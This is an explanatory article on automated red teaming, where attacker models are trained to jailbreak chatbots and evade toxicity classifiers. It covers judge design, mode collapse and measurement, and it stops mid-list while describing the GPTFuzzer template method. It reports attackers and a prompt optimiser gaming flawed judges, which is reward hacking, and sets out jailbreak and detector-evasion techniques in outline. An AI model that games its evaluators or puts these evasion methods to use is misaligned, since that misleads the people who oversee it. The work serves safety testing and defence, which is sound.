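# Language models as attackers: how they find jailbreaks and other failures in AI models

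## Attacker, target and judge

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to respond to the text a person gives it, called the prompt. Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants on such models train them to refuse some requests, such as help with a crime, and to avoid other faults, such as insulting the user or stating falsehoods, but this training is imperfect. Red teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail, so that its developer can fix the failures. At first people did this by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to do most of the work, and large developers now do so routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that took as much computation to train as some of the company's largest training runs of that kind. Anthropic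 has used its own automated tester, Petri, on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The methods share a loop. An attacker model writes a prompt, and the target model, the one under test, responds. A judge reads the response and decides whether it counts as a failure. The judge may be a small classifier, another language model or a person. Its score then guides the next prompt. The names for these parts vary. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the target the "victim", and in Petri the attacker is an "auditor".

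Methods differ most in how they use the score. The simplest use it only to sort replies. Perez and colleagues had a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) write half a million questions one might ask someone. They put each question to a chatbot built on the same model, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. To get a higher yield, a tester can show the attacker its earlier successes as examples, let it read the target's refusal and revise the prompt, or use the scores to retrain the attacker. The attack can also run over several turns of conversation. Some attackers plan every turn in advance, while others read each reply before writing the next message, which takes more computation but lets them change course when a turn goes badly.

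### What the attacker looks for

The most basic test is to make a harmful request directly and see whether the target answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 such requests to three small open models. According to a judge built on the model Qwen3-30B, Vicuna-7B answered 12 of them and the other two models answered none. An attacker that uses only direct requests looks for subjects and wordings that the target's training did not cover.

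If the target refuses, the attacker can keep the request and change how it asks. A prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse is a jailbreak, and a reusable way of recasting the request, such as setting it in fiction, is a tactic. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this recasting as a transformation of a base prompt P into a new prompt P′. The target receives P′, but the judge checks the response against P. This matters because a full answer to a harmless question is not a failure, and Feng and colleagues observed that an untrained attacker tends to drift from the harmful request towards harmless ones over a long conversation.

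Other failures involve no harmful request. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for rewordings of ordinary exam questions that make a model answer wrongly. In their example, a question asking for p if 24 = 2p becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" One language model proposes rewordings. The program keeps those that raise the probability of a chosen wrong answer, a second language model rejects any that changed the meaning, and the best of the remaining rewordings go into the next round. Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot gave out real people's phone numbers as its own, and Anthropic built Petri to look for deception and for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

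The judge can be the hard part with failures of this sort. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, wanted prompts that made GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, state falsehoods. They first had people label 20,000 of the model's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, and trained a judge on the labels. For comparison, they trained another judge on an existing collection of true and false claims. The attacker trained with this second judge learned to produce toxic nonsense, which the judge reliably marked as false.

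### Why this is a search

Nobody can try every prompt. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>94</sup> prompts of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Few of the sensible prompts cause failures, and Liang and colleagues expect failures to be especially rare for leading models, which already answer most benchmark questions correctly. Casper and colleagues compare the task to finding a needle in a haystack if the tester knows exactly what a failure looks like, but they write that it is more often like "searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles".

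Human testers search well but slowly. The human-written collection that Perez and colleagues used for comparison held 2,598 opening questions, while their attacker model generated half a million. OpenAI says it built GPT-Red partly because exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run, and yield too few successful attacks to train a model on. In its test of prompt injection (text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. Human testers are still useful, however. In the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for any of the attacker models, and they took this as a sign that people and models find different failures.

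An attacker's search method depends on how much of the target it can see. With black-box access, it sends text and sees only the responses, as any customer of a commercial chatbot does. With white-box access, meaning access to the target's internals, a program can calculate which token change would most raise the probability of a particular answer, make that change, and repeat. The best-known white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is powerful but slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG took 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce one prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. GCG's prompts also look like gibberish, which a simple filter can catch. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates a text, was about 4,063 on one target, compared with about 9 for prompts written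 by language models. Attacker models generally need only black-box access, and their prompts read like something a user might type.

### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to turn scores into a better attacker. The attacker is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible prompt, and the judge's verdict supplies the *reward*. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple reward, which is low for output that contains no readable attack, slightly higher for an attack that fails, and high for an attack that succeeds. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target responds, the judge scores, and the training program adjusts the attacker's parameters to make high-scoring prompts more probable. After many rounds, the attacker writes successful prompts far more often than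 at the start.

Left alone, this process has two bad habits. The attacker may wander into strings that fool the judge but that no person would write, and it may settle on one successful prompt and repeat it. Most versions therefore add a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, the untrained copy of the attacker. In the form that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, give, training maximises

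average judge score − λ × KL(attacker ‖ reference)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the log of the ratio between a prompt's probability under the attacker and its probability under the reference model, averaged over the prompts the attacker writes. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.05 and the attacker always writes the same successful prompt, one the reference model would produce once in a million tries. The divergence is ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, so the penalty is 0.69 and a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.31. If the attacker instead chooses evenly among a thousand successful prompts, each as improbable as the first, the divergence is ln(1,000), about 6.9, and the score falls only to 0.65. The objective therefore favours variety in principle, but Lee and colleagues find that in practice such training still tends to put nearly all the probability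 on the highest-scoring prompts. This is mode collapse, an attacker's drift towards variations of one or a few prompts, and much of the later work is an attempt to prevent it. SEMA-Auto's training objective still included the penalty in October 2026.

### Measuring what an attacker found

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of requests, for which the judge records a failure. Those two denominators can give very different figures. If an attacker gets K tries at each request and one success is enough, the rate over requests climbs with K even though no single try has improved. Nguyen and colleagues work out the case of independent tries that each succeed 1% of the time: after 90 of them the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>90</sup>, or about 60%. They also saw the effect in practice. Llama 2-7B was one of the models that answered none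 of the 50 plain requests, but when they sent it each request 100 times, in the same words, the same judge recorded a failure for half of them. (Some of the responses were incoherent, and judges make mistakes.)

Diversity is how different the successful prompts are from one another, and any report of it needs to state how it was measured. Perez and colleagues counted the runs of words that the prompts shared. Later researchers often use a model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then average the similarity of every pair.

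Coverage is the share of possible kinds of failure that a search has found. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as the fraction of categories on a fixed list, six in their case, with at least one failure above a threshold. Missing a kind of failure that is not on the list does not lower the figure. Padmakumar and colleagues instead report a separate success rate for each goal. They warn that an attacker trained against a general content-safety judge might learn to elicit only profanity, which a single overall rate would hide.

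A prompt found against one model transfers if it also works on another. When prompts transfer, a developer can practise on a cheap open model and apply the results to an expensive closed one. Lee and colleagues found that many of their prompts worked on models not used in the attacker's training. But Feng and colleagues describe four strongly safety-trained models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, as out of reach for an attacker trained only on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, so they trained a separate attacker directly against each.

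To be compared, attackers must also face the same requests and the same judge. A survey of the field by Mazeika and colleagues in early 2024 found at least nine different set-ups. The length of response the target was allowed to produce, which nobody had standardised, could shift a success rate by up to 30%. The team built HarmBench to standardise these comparisons. Its plain requests are 510 harmful behaviours, of which 200 stand alone, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. The team drew on the usage policies of four AI companies and removed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. They reserved 410 behaviours for testing, and nobody may tune an attack or a defence on these.

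In HarmBench, an attack method turns each behaviour into test prompts, the target responds, and a trained judge, a version of Llama 2 13B, decides whether the response exhibits the behaviour. For copyrighted text, a program checks for the text itself. A clear attempt counts as a success even if the result is useless, such as malicious code that doesn't run. This keeps a target's safety training separate from its competence, but it also means that the success rate does not measure harm done. In the first comparison, of 18 attack methods against 33 models, every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Researchers still use the benchmark. With one attempt per request, which may be a conversation of several turns, the SEMA-Auto attackers succeeded on an average of 59.6% of HarmBench's standard test requests across the four strongly trained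 models.

### One trick or ten

Suppose a developer runs two attackers on the same 100 plain requests. Attacker A gets the target model to comply with 95 of them, always with the same tactic. Attacker B succeeds on 80, using ten tactics that each work on eight requests. A is better by attack success rate, 95% to 80%.

Diversity can be measured by the average similarity between pairs of successful prompts, where a lower average means more diversity. If two prompts have a similarity of 0.95 when they share a tactic and 0.5 when they don't, A's successful prompts average 0.95. Only 280 of the 3,160 pairs among B's 80 prompts share a tactic, so B's average is about 0.54. If coverage means the share of these ten tactics that a search has found, A covers 10% and B covers 100%.

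The difference matters when the developer tries to fix the model. Safety tuning means training the target further on the prompts the attacker found, paired with safe responses. Suppose it works perfectly on every tactic it includes and does nothing for the others. A developer who has only A's results fixes one weakness, sees A's success rate fall from 95% to zero, and might well conclude that the model is safe. But if A's tactic was one of B's ten, B still breaks 72 requests. A developer with B's results would fix all ten weaknesses, including the one A found. B's run is therefore much more useful for finding out what is wrong with the model, though only A's run reveals that its tactic works on nearly any subject, which is a reason to fix that weakness first.

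Real attackers differ in this way. *WildTeaming at Scale* compared three methods on HarmBench requests with Vicuna-7B as the target: AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to vary human-written jailbreaks; PAIR, in which a language model revises its prompt after each response; and the paper's own method, which combines tactics collected from real users. For each number from one to five, it measured how often a method found that many clearly different successful prompts for the same request within 30 tries, then averaged the five rates.

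| Method | Requests broken at least once | Average rate for one to five different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% |
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% |

The three methods score nearly the same on the usual measure. On the second, AutoDAN scores just below 20%, which is the score a method would get if it always found one working prompt and never a different one.

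## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, 2022 to 2023

In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) credit Perez and colleagues with being the first to use reinforcement learning to train an attacker. The 2022 experiment by Perez's team is still useful for seeing what such training adds, because the team ran four ways of writing test questions against the same target and scored them all with the same judge.

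The chatbot and the attacker were both built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, with a different hand-written prompt for each role. For the judge, the team fine-tuned (trained further) a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a collection of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. Given a question and a reply, the judge outputs a probability r that the reply is offensive. The team counted a reply as a failure if r was at least 0.5.

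### Four ways to write a question

Zero-shot prompting gives the attacker no examples. The team wrote a one-line heading for a list of questions, let Gopher continue the list, and cut each item off at its first question mark. This produced the half million questions, 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply. The team could usually find a heading for a new topic in a few minutes.

Few-shot prompting puts five earlier questions into the list that the attacker continues, and leaves the attacker's parameters unchanged. A program draws the five at random from the zero-shot questions, each with a probability proportional to e<sup>r/T</sup>, where r is the score of the question's reply and the temperature T sets how strongly the draw favours past successes. The team used T = 0.1, so a question whose reply had scored 0.9 was about 3,000 (e<sup>8</sup>) times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply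 had scored 0.1.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the attacker on 90% of the 18,444 successful zero-shot questions so that it would write more questions like them. They went through the set only once to keep the output varied.

Reinforcement learning started from this fine-tuned attacker. The algorithm, advantage actor-critic, adds a small network that predicts the question's reward as the attacker writes it. Training raises the probability of the question's tokens when the reward exceeds the prediction and lowers it when the reward falls short. The reward was −ln(1 − r), except that any output without a question mark received −3.

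That formula has no upper limit. It gives 0.11 when the judge's probability is 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Raising the judge's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds about four times as much reward as raising it from 0.1 to 0.5, although only the second change adds to the count of failures. An attacker gets the most reward by finding questions that bring the judge's probability close to 1 and asking them repeatedly.

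The team foresaw this and added the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, which was the fine-tuned attacker before reinforcement learning. They weighted the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, and tried three values of α. For comparison, they used human-written questions from BAD.

| Source of the questions | Replies judged offensive | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
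| Zero-shot prompting | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with its closest match among 1,000 others, so a high figure means little variety. The last column counts the distinct three-word sequences in the questions, so a low figure means little variety.

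### How the attacker came to repeat itself

With the weakest penalty, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, about eleven times the zero-shot rate. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

A small change in the penalty led to this. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 reduced the penalty's weight from 0.67 to 0.43 times that of the reward. The success rate tripled, and the share of distinct three-word runs fell from 60.5% to 23.3%. Most of that fall came between 0.4 and 0.35, so a developer tuning α may get little warning before variety drops sharply.

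Plain zero-shot prompting had already found this weakness. When Perez and colleagues grouped the successful zero-shot questions by meaning, one group contained questions about becoming invisible or escaping all consequences. Replies that mentioned invisibility were offensive 46.3% of the time. The strongest attacker got its high rate largely by repeating this kind of question. That showed how reliably the question worked, but the 42.3% rate is a poor measure of how many different things were wrong with the chatbot.

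Reinforcement learning looks better at α = 0.4, where its questions succeeded slightly more often than the human ones and were nearly as varied. But few-shot prompting achieved a similar success rate with less compute, using a 7-billion-parameter Gopher as the attacker. When the team lowered the temperature to 0.001, so that the examples were almost always past successes, this attacker succeeded 13.4% of the time, against 13.9% for the much larger attacker trained with reinforcement learning. The share of distinct three-word runs stayed at 79.1%, but 36.1% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for the reinforcement-learned attacker. On this target, the mild version of the training therefore did more to make the questions polite than to find extra failures, and only the harsher versions had clearly higher success rates.

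This is mode collapse, and both Zheng and colleagues and *Active Attacks* (2025) trace it to a reward that an attacker can keep earning by repeating a few successful patterns. (Researchers have since tried remedies such as rewards for novelty and archives of past attacks.) In 2023, Casper and colleagues trained GPT-2-large as an attacker and included a reward for prompts that differed from others in the same batch. When they removed this reward in their search for false statements, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. In their search for toxic text, the attacker trained without it wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them drew a toxic reply.

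### What the questions turned up

The chatbot's offensive replies fell into recognisable groups. It went along with questions that asked it to imagine doing something unethical, insulted the person it was talking to, and told discriminatory jokes. One joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, which suggests that such replies could be reduced by removing these jokes from the text. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not occur in the BAD conversations, so the attacker had found some failures that the paid workers had missed.

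Perez and colleagues used prompting, without reinforcement learning, to look for four other kinds of failure. The first was leaked training data. A program checked the replies to the half million zero-shot questions for any run of 13 words that also appeared in the training text, and found 1,709 such replies. In 821 of them, the run appeared only once in the training text, so a passage can leak even if it isn't repeated there.

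For contact details, the attacker wrote 100,000 questions for each kind of detail, and a pattern-matching program searched the replies. It found phone numbers in 3,206 replies. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 were in the training text, including about 200 helplines. The chatbot sometimes gave out a suicide helpline when it was irrelevant. The program also found email addresses in 11,683 replies and US social security numbers in 1,006. Of the different social security numbers, 32 were in the training text, and 31 of those looked fake. Only one reply contained a home address, which was apparently invented. The team concluded that the risk of the chatbot revealing home addresses was low, but this result holds only for the kind of question the attacker wrote.

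Testing for bias required many replies, because a single reply can't show that a chatbot treats one group worse than another. The attacker generated names of groups and question templates to put them in, and the team compared how often the replies about each group were offensive. Replies about majority groups, such as white men, were offensive relatively often, and the team suspected that the chatbot's hand-written introduction was the cause. Some of the generated groups, such as gnomes and people who like brunch, weren't useful, and the team recommended that people review the results of such a search.

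Finally, the attacker used several methods to hold conversations of up to 16 turns with the chatbot, 4,000 with each method. With every method designed to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and a run of offensive replies made the next one more likely to be offensive.

### Training against the judge that keeps the score

A classifier for offensive language makes many more mistakes that an attacker could exploit than a program that looks for 13 matching words. The classifier Perez and colleagues used was right 84.5% of the time on BAD conversations held back for testing. The team also found that it relied on an irrelevant cue, the position of a turn in the conversation. It marked the attacker's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In the BAD conversations, the person trying to provoke the chatbot always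 spoke first, so odd-numbered turns were more often offensive. When the team put a "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered turn, the excess disappeared.

Errors like these matter more once the judge's score becomes a reward. When a judge only counts zero-shot results, wrongly flagging a few harmless replies adds a little noise. But reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score, and a mistake by the judge raises it as much as a real failure does. If the mistakes are easier to trigger, the attacker will drift towards them, and when the same judge then measures the result, the success rate goes up either way. The 42.3% for the strongest attacker in 2022 was measured this way, with the same classifier supplying both the reward and the count. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and the chatbot's answers about invisibility do seem to have been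 nasty, but the figure doesn't distinguish nasty replies from misjudged ones. The team advised treating a flawed classifier's output as a list of candidates for other classifiers or people to check.

Casper and colleagues give the clearest case of an attacker exploiting a flawed judge. They trained a judge on an existing collection of true and false claims, and it rated 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false. An attacker trained against this judge drew statements that the judge rated false 95% of the time, but those statements had "no apparent tendency to be untruthful". By that rate alone, this attacker was better than the one trained using labels from people. A judge trained on ChatGPT's labels instead was easy to exploit in the same way.

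The results from their better judge are also somewhat doubtful. With it, the share of statements rated false rose from 30% to 74%, and the attacker learned to write about American politics. The team takes this as a sign that the judge had generalised, because its training examples contained hardly any politics: among the statements that people had labelled false, none mentioned Republicans and one mentioned Democrats. But the attacker could instead have found a subject that the judge handled poorly and tended to label false. Many of the elicited statements are too garbled to show which explanation is right. Their separate experiment on toxic text is more convincing, because a second classifier did the final count. It rated under 1% of the target's ordinary output toxic, and 31% of its output under attack. That check was not fully independent, though, because the second classifier had also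 labelled the first one's training data.

Later work also contains misjudged replies. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a question about whether one's cat is a good friend among its successful attacks on a Llama 2 chatbot. The chatbot replied politely that cats are not capable of friendship, and the reward classifier gave this reply a 0.9871 probability of being toxic. The same problem occurs outside red teaming. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that was improving another model's instructions found that the judge gave weight to certain keywords. It wrapped every answer in those keywords, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in substance.

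### An attacker aimed at the classifier

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used a language model to attack a toxicity classifier rather than a chatbot. The attacker is given a provocative remark and writes a toxic response, which the classifier should fail to recognise as toxic. People act as the judge. The response has to be *implicitly* toxic, meaning it insults or demeans without using abusive words, for instance through sarcasm or euphemism.

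Attack success rate here means a classifier's miss rate, the share of toxic responses that it classified as non-toxic. Three annotators labelled each response as toxic or not, and the rate is based on their labels.

Prompting alone could produce toxic responses that classifiers usually missed. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, for implicitly toxic responses and tested five classifiers on them. The miss rate ranged from 58.47% for Davinci003, an OpenAI language model that they instructed to act as a classifier, to 96.69% for Google's Perspective API, a widely used moderation service. They then used reinforcement learning, in a three-stage method, to try to raise these rates.

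**Supervised warm-up.** The team collected GPT-3.5-turbo's responses to 14,712 remarks that workers had made in the BAD conversations, then fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, to imitate those responses. The resulting attacker could write implicitly toxic responses, but some of its responses were still openly abusive or harmless.

**A reward model.** This is a second model, also built on LLaMA-13B, which learns to give each response a score R. Such models usually learn from comparisons, in which a labeller says which of two responses is better. The team found that labellers disagreed when both responses were openly abusive, or when neither was. They had GPT-3.5-turbo sort every response into one of three classes instead: non-toxic, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic. Any implicitly toxic response then counts as better than any response from the other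 two classes to the same remark. For each such pair, training lowers the quantity

−log σ(R(x, y<sub>w</sub>) − R(x, y<sub>l</sub>))

where x is the remark, y<sub>w</sub> the implicitly toxic response, y<sub>l</sub> the other one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two responses score the same, the quantity is 0.69. If the implicitly toxic one is ahead by 3, it is 0.05.

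**Reinforcement learning.** The attacker then trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. The score R was not quite enough as a reward. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled responses as implicit if they lacked abusive words, but good classifiers do more than look for such words, and could still catch some of these responses. The team therefore subtracted the verdict of an actual classifier:

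R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − αP(toxic | x, y)

P is the probability of toxicity according to a small classifier trained on BAD, and α, set to 5, is its weight. (This α is unrelated to the one in the 2022 experiment.) The full reward also subtracts the usual penalty, β KL(attacker ‖ reference model), where β is 0.1 and the reference model is the attacker after the warm-up. The team added the penalty to keep the attacker from exploiting the reward model's errors, and they saw signs of this over-optimisation when β was too small.

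The reward model is needed because rewarding the attacker only for a low P would favor harmless responses, which get a low P more easily than implicitly toxic ones. Suppose the classifier gives an openly abusive response a P of 0.95, an implicitly toxic one 0.10 and a polite one 0.02. If the reward is just −P, the polite response gets the highest reward. Now suppose the reward model scores the three at −4, 2 and −1. With α = 5, the combined rewards are −8.75, 1.5 and −1.1, so the implicitly toxic response gets the highest reward.

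The team confirmed this by removing each part of the reward in turn. The last column of the table, the product of the two before it, shows the share of all responses that were toxic and got past a classifier, averaged over the five classifiers.

| Training | Toxic, according to people | Miss rate on the toxic ones | Toxic and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 54.02% | 76.67% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 58.84% | 86.58% | 51% |
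| Without the classifier term P | 54.61% | 81.75% | 45% |
| Without the reward model R | 20.90% | 86.34% | 18% |

Without the reward model, the attacker mostly learned to give harmless responses. Its miss rate was still within a quarter of a point of the best one, because the miss rate excludes harmless responses. The two attackers would look equally good if judged by miss rate alone.

### A large gain on one classifier

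The results for the separate classifiers show how much the attacker's success depended on which one was in the reward.

| Classifier | In the reward? | Miss rate after warm-up | Miss rate after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | Yes | 64.29% | 90.16% |
| ToxiGen | No | 69.05% | 82.51% |
| Davinci003 | No | 58.34% | 62.85% |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 94.64% | 97.81% |
| Perspective API | No | 97.03% | 99.55% |

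(The paper's abstract gives 90.04% for BAD. The figure in the results table is the better one to use, since it agrees with a later result in the same paper, that the BAD classifier caught 9.84% of these responses.)

The miss rate rose by about 26 points on BAD and by an average of about 6 points on the other four classifiers. Two of those four, the commercial services, had miss rates that were already close to the maximum. Davinci003's miss rate rose by only 4.5 points, though it could have risen much more.

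The attacker responded to 311 test remarks. After the warm-up, people judged 168 of its responses toxic, and the BAD classifier missed 108 of those. After reinforcement learning, people judged 183 toxic, and BAD missed 165. The share of all responses that were toxic and missed by BAD therefore rose from about 35% to 53%. For Davinci003, that share rose from about 32% (98 responses) to 37% (115 responses).

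The samples are small enough that chance could explain some of these changes. If one treats the two sets of responses as independent samples, the standard error on the change in Davinci003's miss rate is about 5 points, which is more than the change itself. The rise on BAD is about six times its standard error. Wen and colleagues conclude that the effect carries over to classifiers that weren't used in training, because all of the miss rates went up. That seems right for ToxiGen, whose miss rate rose by 13 points, or about three standard errors. But the ToxiGen and BAD classifiers are both RoBERTa-base models, fine-tuned on different data, so they may well miss the same kinds of responses. For Davinci003, the strongest of the five classifiers and the one least like BAD, the experiment doesn't establish that reinforcement learning affected the miss rate at all.

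This is a milder version of what happened to Casper and colleagues. People checked the responses and found them toxic, so the attacker wasn't scoring with nonsense. Still, most of what it learned in the last stage seems to have been about one classifier and its close relative. If the paper had reported only the BAD figure, the attack would have looked far more general than it was.

The responses became slightly less varied. Distinct-4, the share of four-word sequences that differ from one another, fell from 0.91 after the warm-up to 0.85 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.93 for GPT-3.5-turbo's own responses. The drop was much smaller than the collapse of 2022, probably because of the set-up. Perez and colleagues' attacker always started from the same heading, so it could write the same question every time. This attacker has to answer a different remark each time, and the reward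 model can give a low score to a response that doesn't fit. The attacker also used a fairly broad range of indirect devices. In its responses to 50 remarks, the team found an average of 1.4 devices per toxic response. A smaller attacker with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 0.89, mostly sarcasm.

### Noisy labels and retrained classifiers

The reward model was limited by the quality of its labels, which came from GPT-3.5-turbo, a mediocre labeller. In a preliminary test, GPT-3.5-turbo recognised only 68.8% of the implicitly toxic responses it had written itself. When the team checked its labels by hand, they found that nearly 30% of the responses labelled non-toxic were implicitly toxic. Each comparison that used one of these trained the reward model to score down the kind of response it was supposed to favour. The responses GPT-3.5-turbo missed were likely the best hidden, so the errors probably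 weakened the attacker most on the responses that are hardest to detect. The miss rates in the paper are therefore not an upper limit on what such an attacker could do. The team suggests using GPT-4, or ultimately human experts, as better labellers.

To build a better toxicity classifier, the team then added 4,000 human-labelled toxic responses, half from GPT-3.5-turbo and half from the attacker trained by reinforcement learning, to the BAD data and fine-tuned a new RoBERTa-base model on the combined set. It detected 78.69% of the attacker's toxic test responses, compared with 9.84% for the old BAD classifier. The figure rose from 35.91% to 82.32% on GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic responses and from 75.15% to 78.16% on BAD itself.

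Most of that gain did not need reinforcement learning. A classifier trained without the attacker's responses still caught 71.58% of them, so the attacker's own data added about 7 points. The figures all measure recall, the share of toxic responses that a classifier catches, so a classifier that called everything toxic would score 100%. All 4,000 of the added responses were toxic and written by language models. The new classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise how such models write, in which case it would flag their harmless responses too. A test on harmless responses from the same models would have shown whether it did. The team also didn't train a fresh attacker against the new classifier, so the result shows only that it recognises the old attack. Perez and colleagues had suggested in 2022 training attacker and target together, each against the other, and large developers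 have since adopted attackers of that kind.

This matters for red teaming in general, because the judge that rewards an attacker of the 2022 type is much like these classifiers and was trained on the same conversations as the BAD classifier. If a chatbot answers with well-hidden contempt, such a judge will probably score the reply as harmless, and the attacker will learn to avoid the question that drew it. False alarms inflate the success rate, but people can find them by reading the successes. Misses are not counted among the successes, so somebody has to read the replies that the judge scored as harmless to find them.

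### Separate judges for training and scoring

One remedy is to train the attacker with one judge and measure it with others. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the 2023 study, did this with Chinese text. It used GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward during training and seven other detectors, including GPT-5.4 and two commercial moderation services, for testing. A separate check determined which responses were toxic.

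Reinforcement learning still helped under these conditions. The average miss rate across the seven detectors rose from 59.51% after the supervised stage to 68.36%, and the number of toxic responses to the 1,361 test contexts rose from 725 to 1,055. The share of responses that were both toxic and missed therefore rose from about 32% to 53%. GPT-5.4's miss rate rose from 55.86% to 67.49%, a larger increase than Davinci003's in 2023 and on a much larger sample. So an attacker can learn to hide toxicity in ways that carry over to detectors it never trained against. Unlike in the earlier study, the reward came from a general-purpose language model rather than a small specialised classifier, which may have left the attacker fewer narrow quirks to exploit.

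Kang and colleagues also repeated the test of rewarding the attacker only for evading detection, and the effect was stronger than in 2023. Under that reward, 9.60% of the attacker's output was toxic, compared with 77.51% under the full reward. The rest included irrelevant or barely meaningful text that got past the detector because it contained nothing toxic.

Attackers trained against a judge do not always learn to game it. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attackers on the verdicts of language-model judges that applied written criteria, then counted successes with the detectors in garak, an open-source testing tool. The trained attackers outperformed untrained ones even on goals they had not trained for, and the team found no significant examples of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They attributed this to detailed instructions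 for the attacker and to the variety of the judges' criteria, since a trick that fools a judge under one set of criteria will often fail under another.

Changing judges helps less if they all make the same mistakes. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies from attacked models that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. They agreed with the judge on 1,437, or about 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies, and their errors overlapped. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on replies that all of the others had misjudged. The sample makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it leaves out the plain refusals that the first judge had correctly marked as harmless. But an attacker in training is rewarded for the replies that a judge marks as harmful, so the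 sample is a fair test of judges used in training.

One attack in that study is a variant of GCG that, unlike ordinary GCG, uses a judge's score to guide its search. On replies that ordinary GCG drew from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one 64% of the time. On replies from the judge-guided version, it did so 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also followed several attacks from early steps to late ones and found that people did not judge the replies to be consistently more harmful as the search went on. It recommends collecting several replies that the judge marks as harmful for each request, instead of stopping at the first, because the chance that at least one is a real failure grows with the number collected.

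## Attackers that rewrite templates and learn from refusals, from 2023

To train an attacker with reinforcement learning, testers must be able to change its parameters and score many prompts. By 2023, ordinary chat models followed instructions well enough that testers could use them as attackers without this training. In the methods below, the attacker's parameters mostly stay fixed, and a program selects which earlier prompts and replies to show the attacker next.

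### Templates with a slot for the request

People had already written many jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Many were templates, passages that set up a role or scenario and leave a slot for any request. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a template that worked on one version of ChatGPT but failed on the next. After the researchers added some text to it, it worked on both. The update had apparently protected the model against the original template but not against variations of it.

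To search for such variations, the team borrowed from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it altered inputs until something breaks. GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates and repeats five steps until it runs out of queries (prompts sent to the target):

1. Pick a template from the pool.
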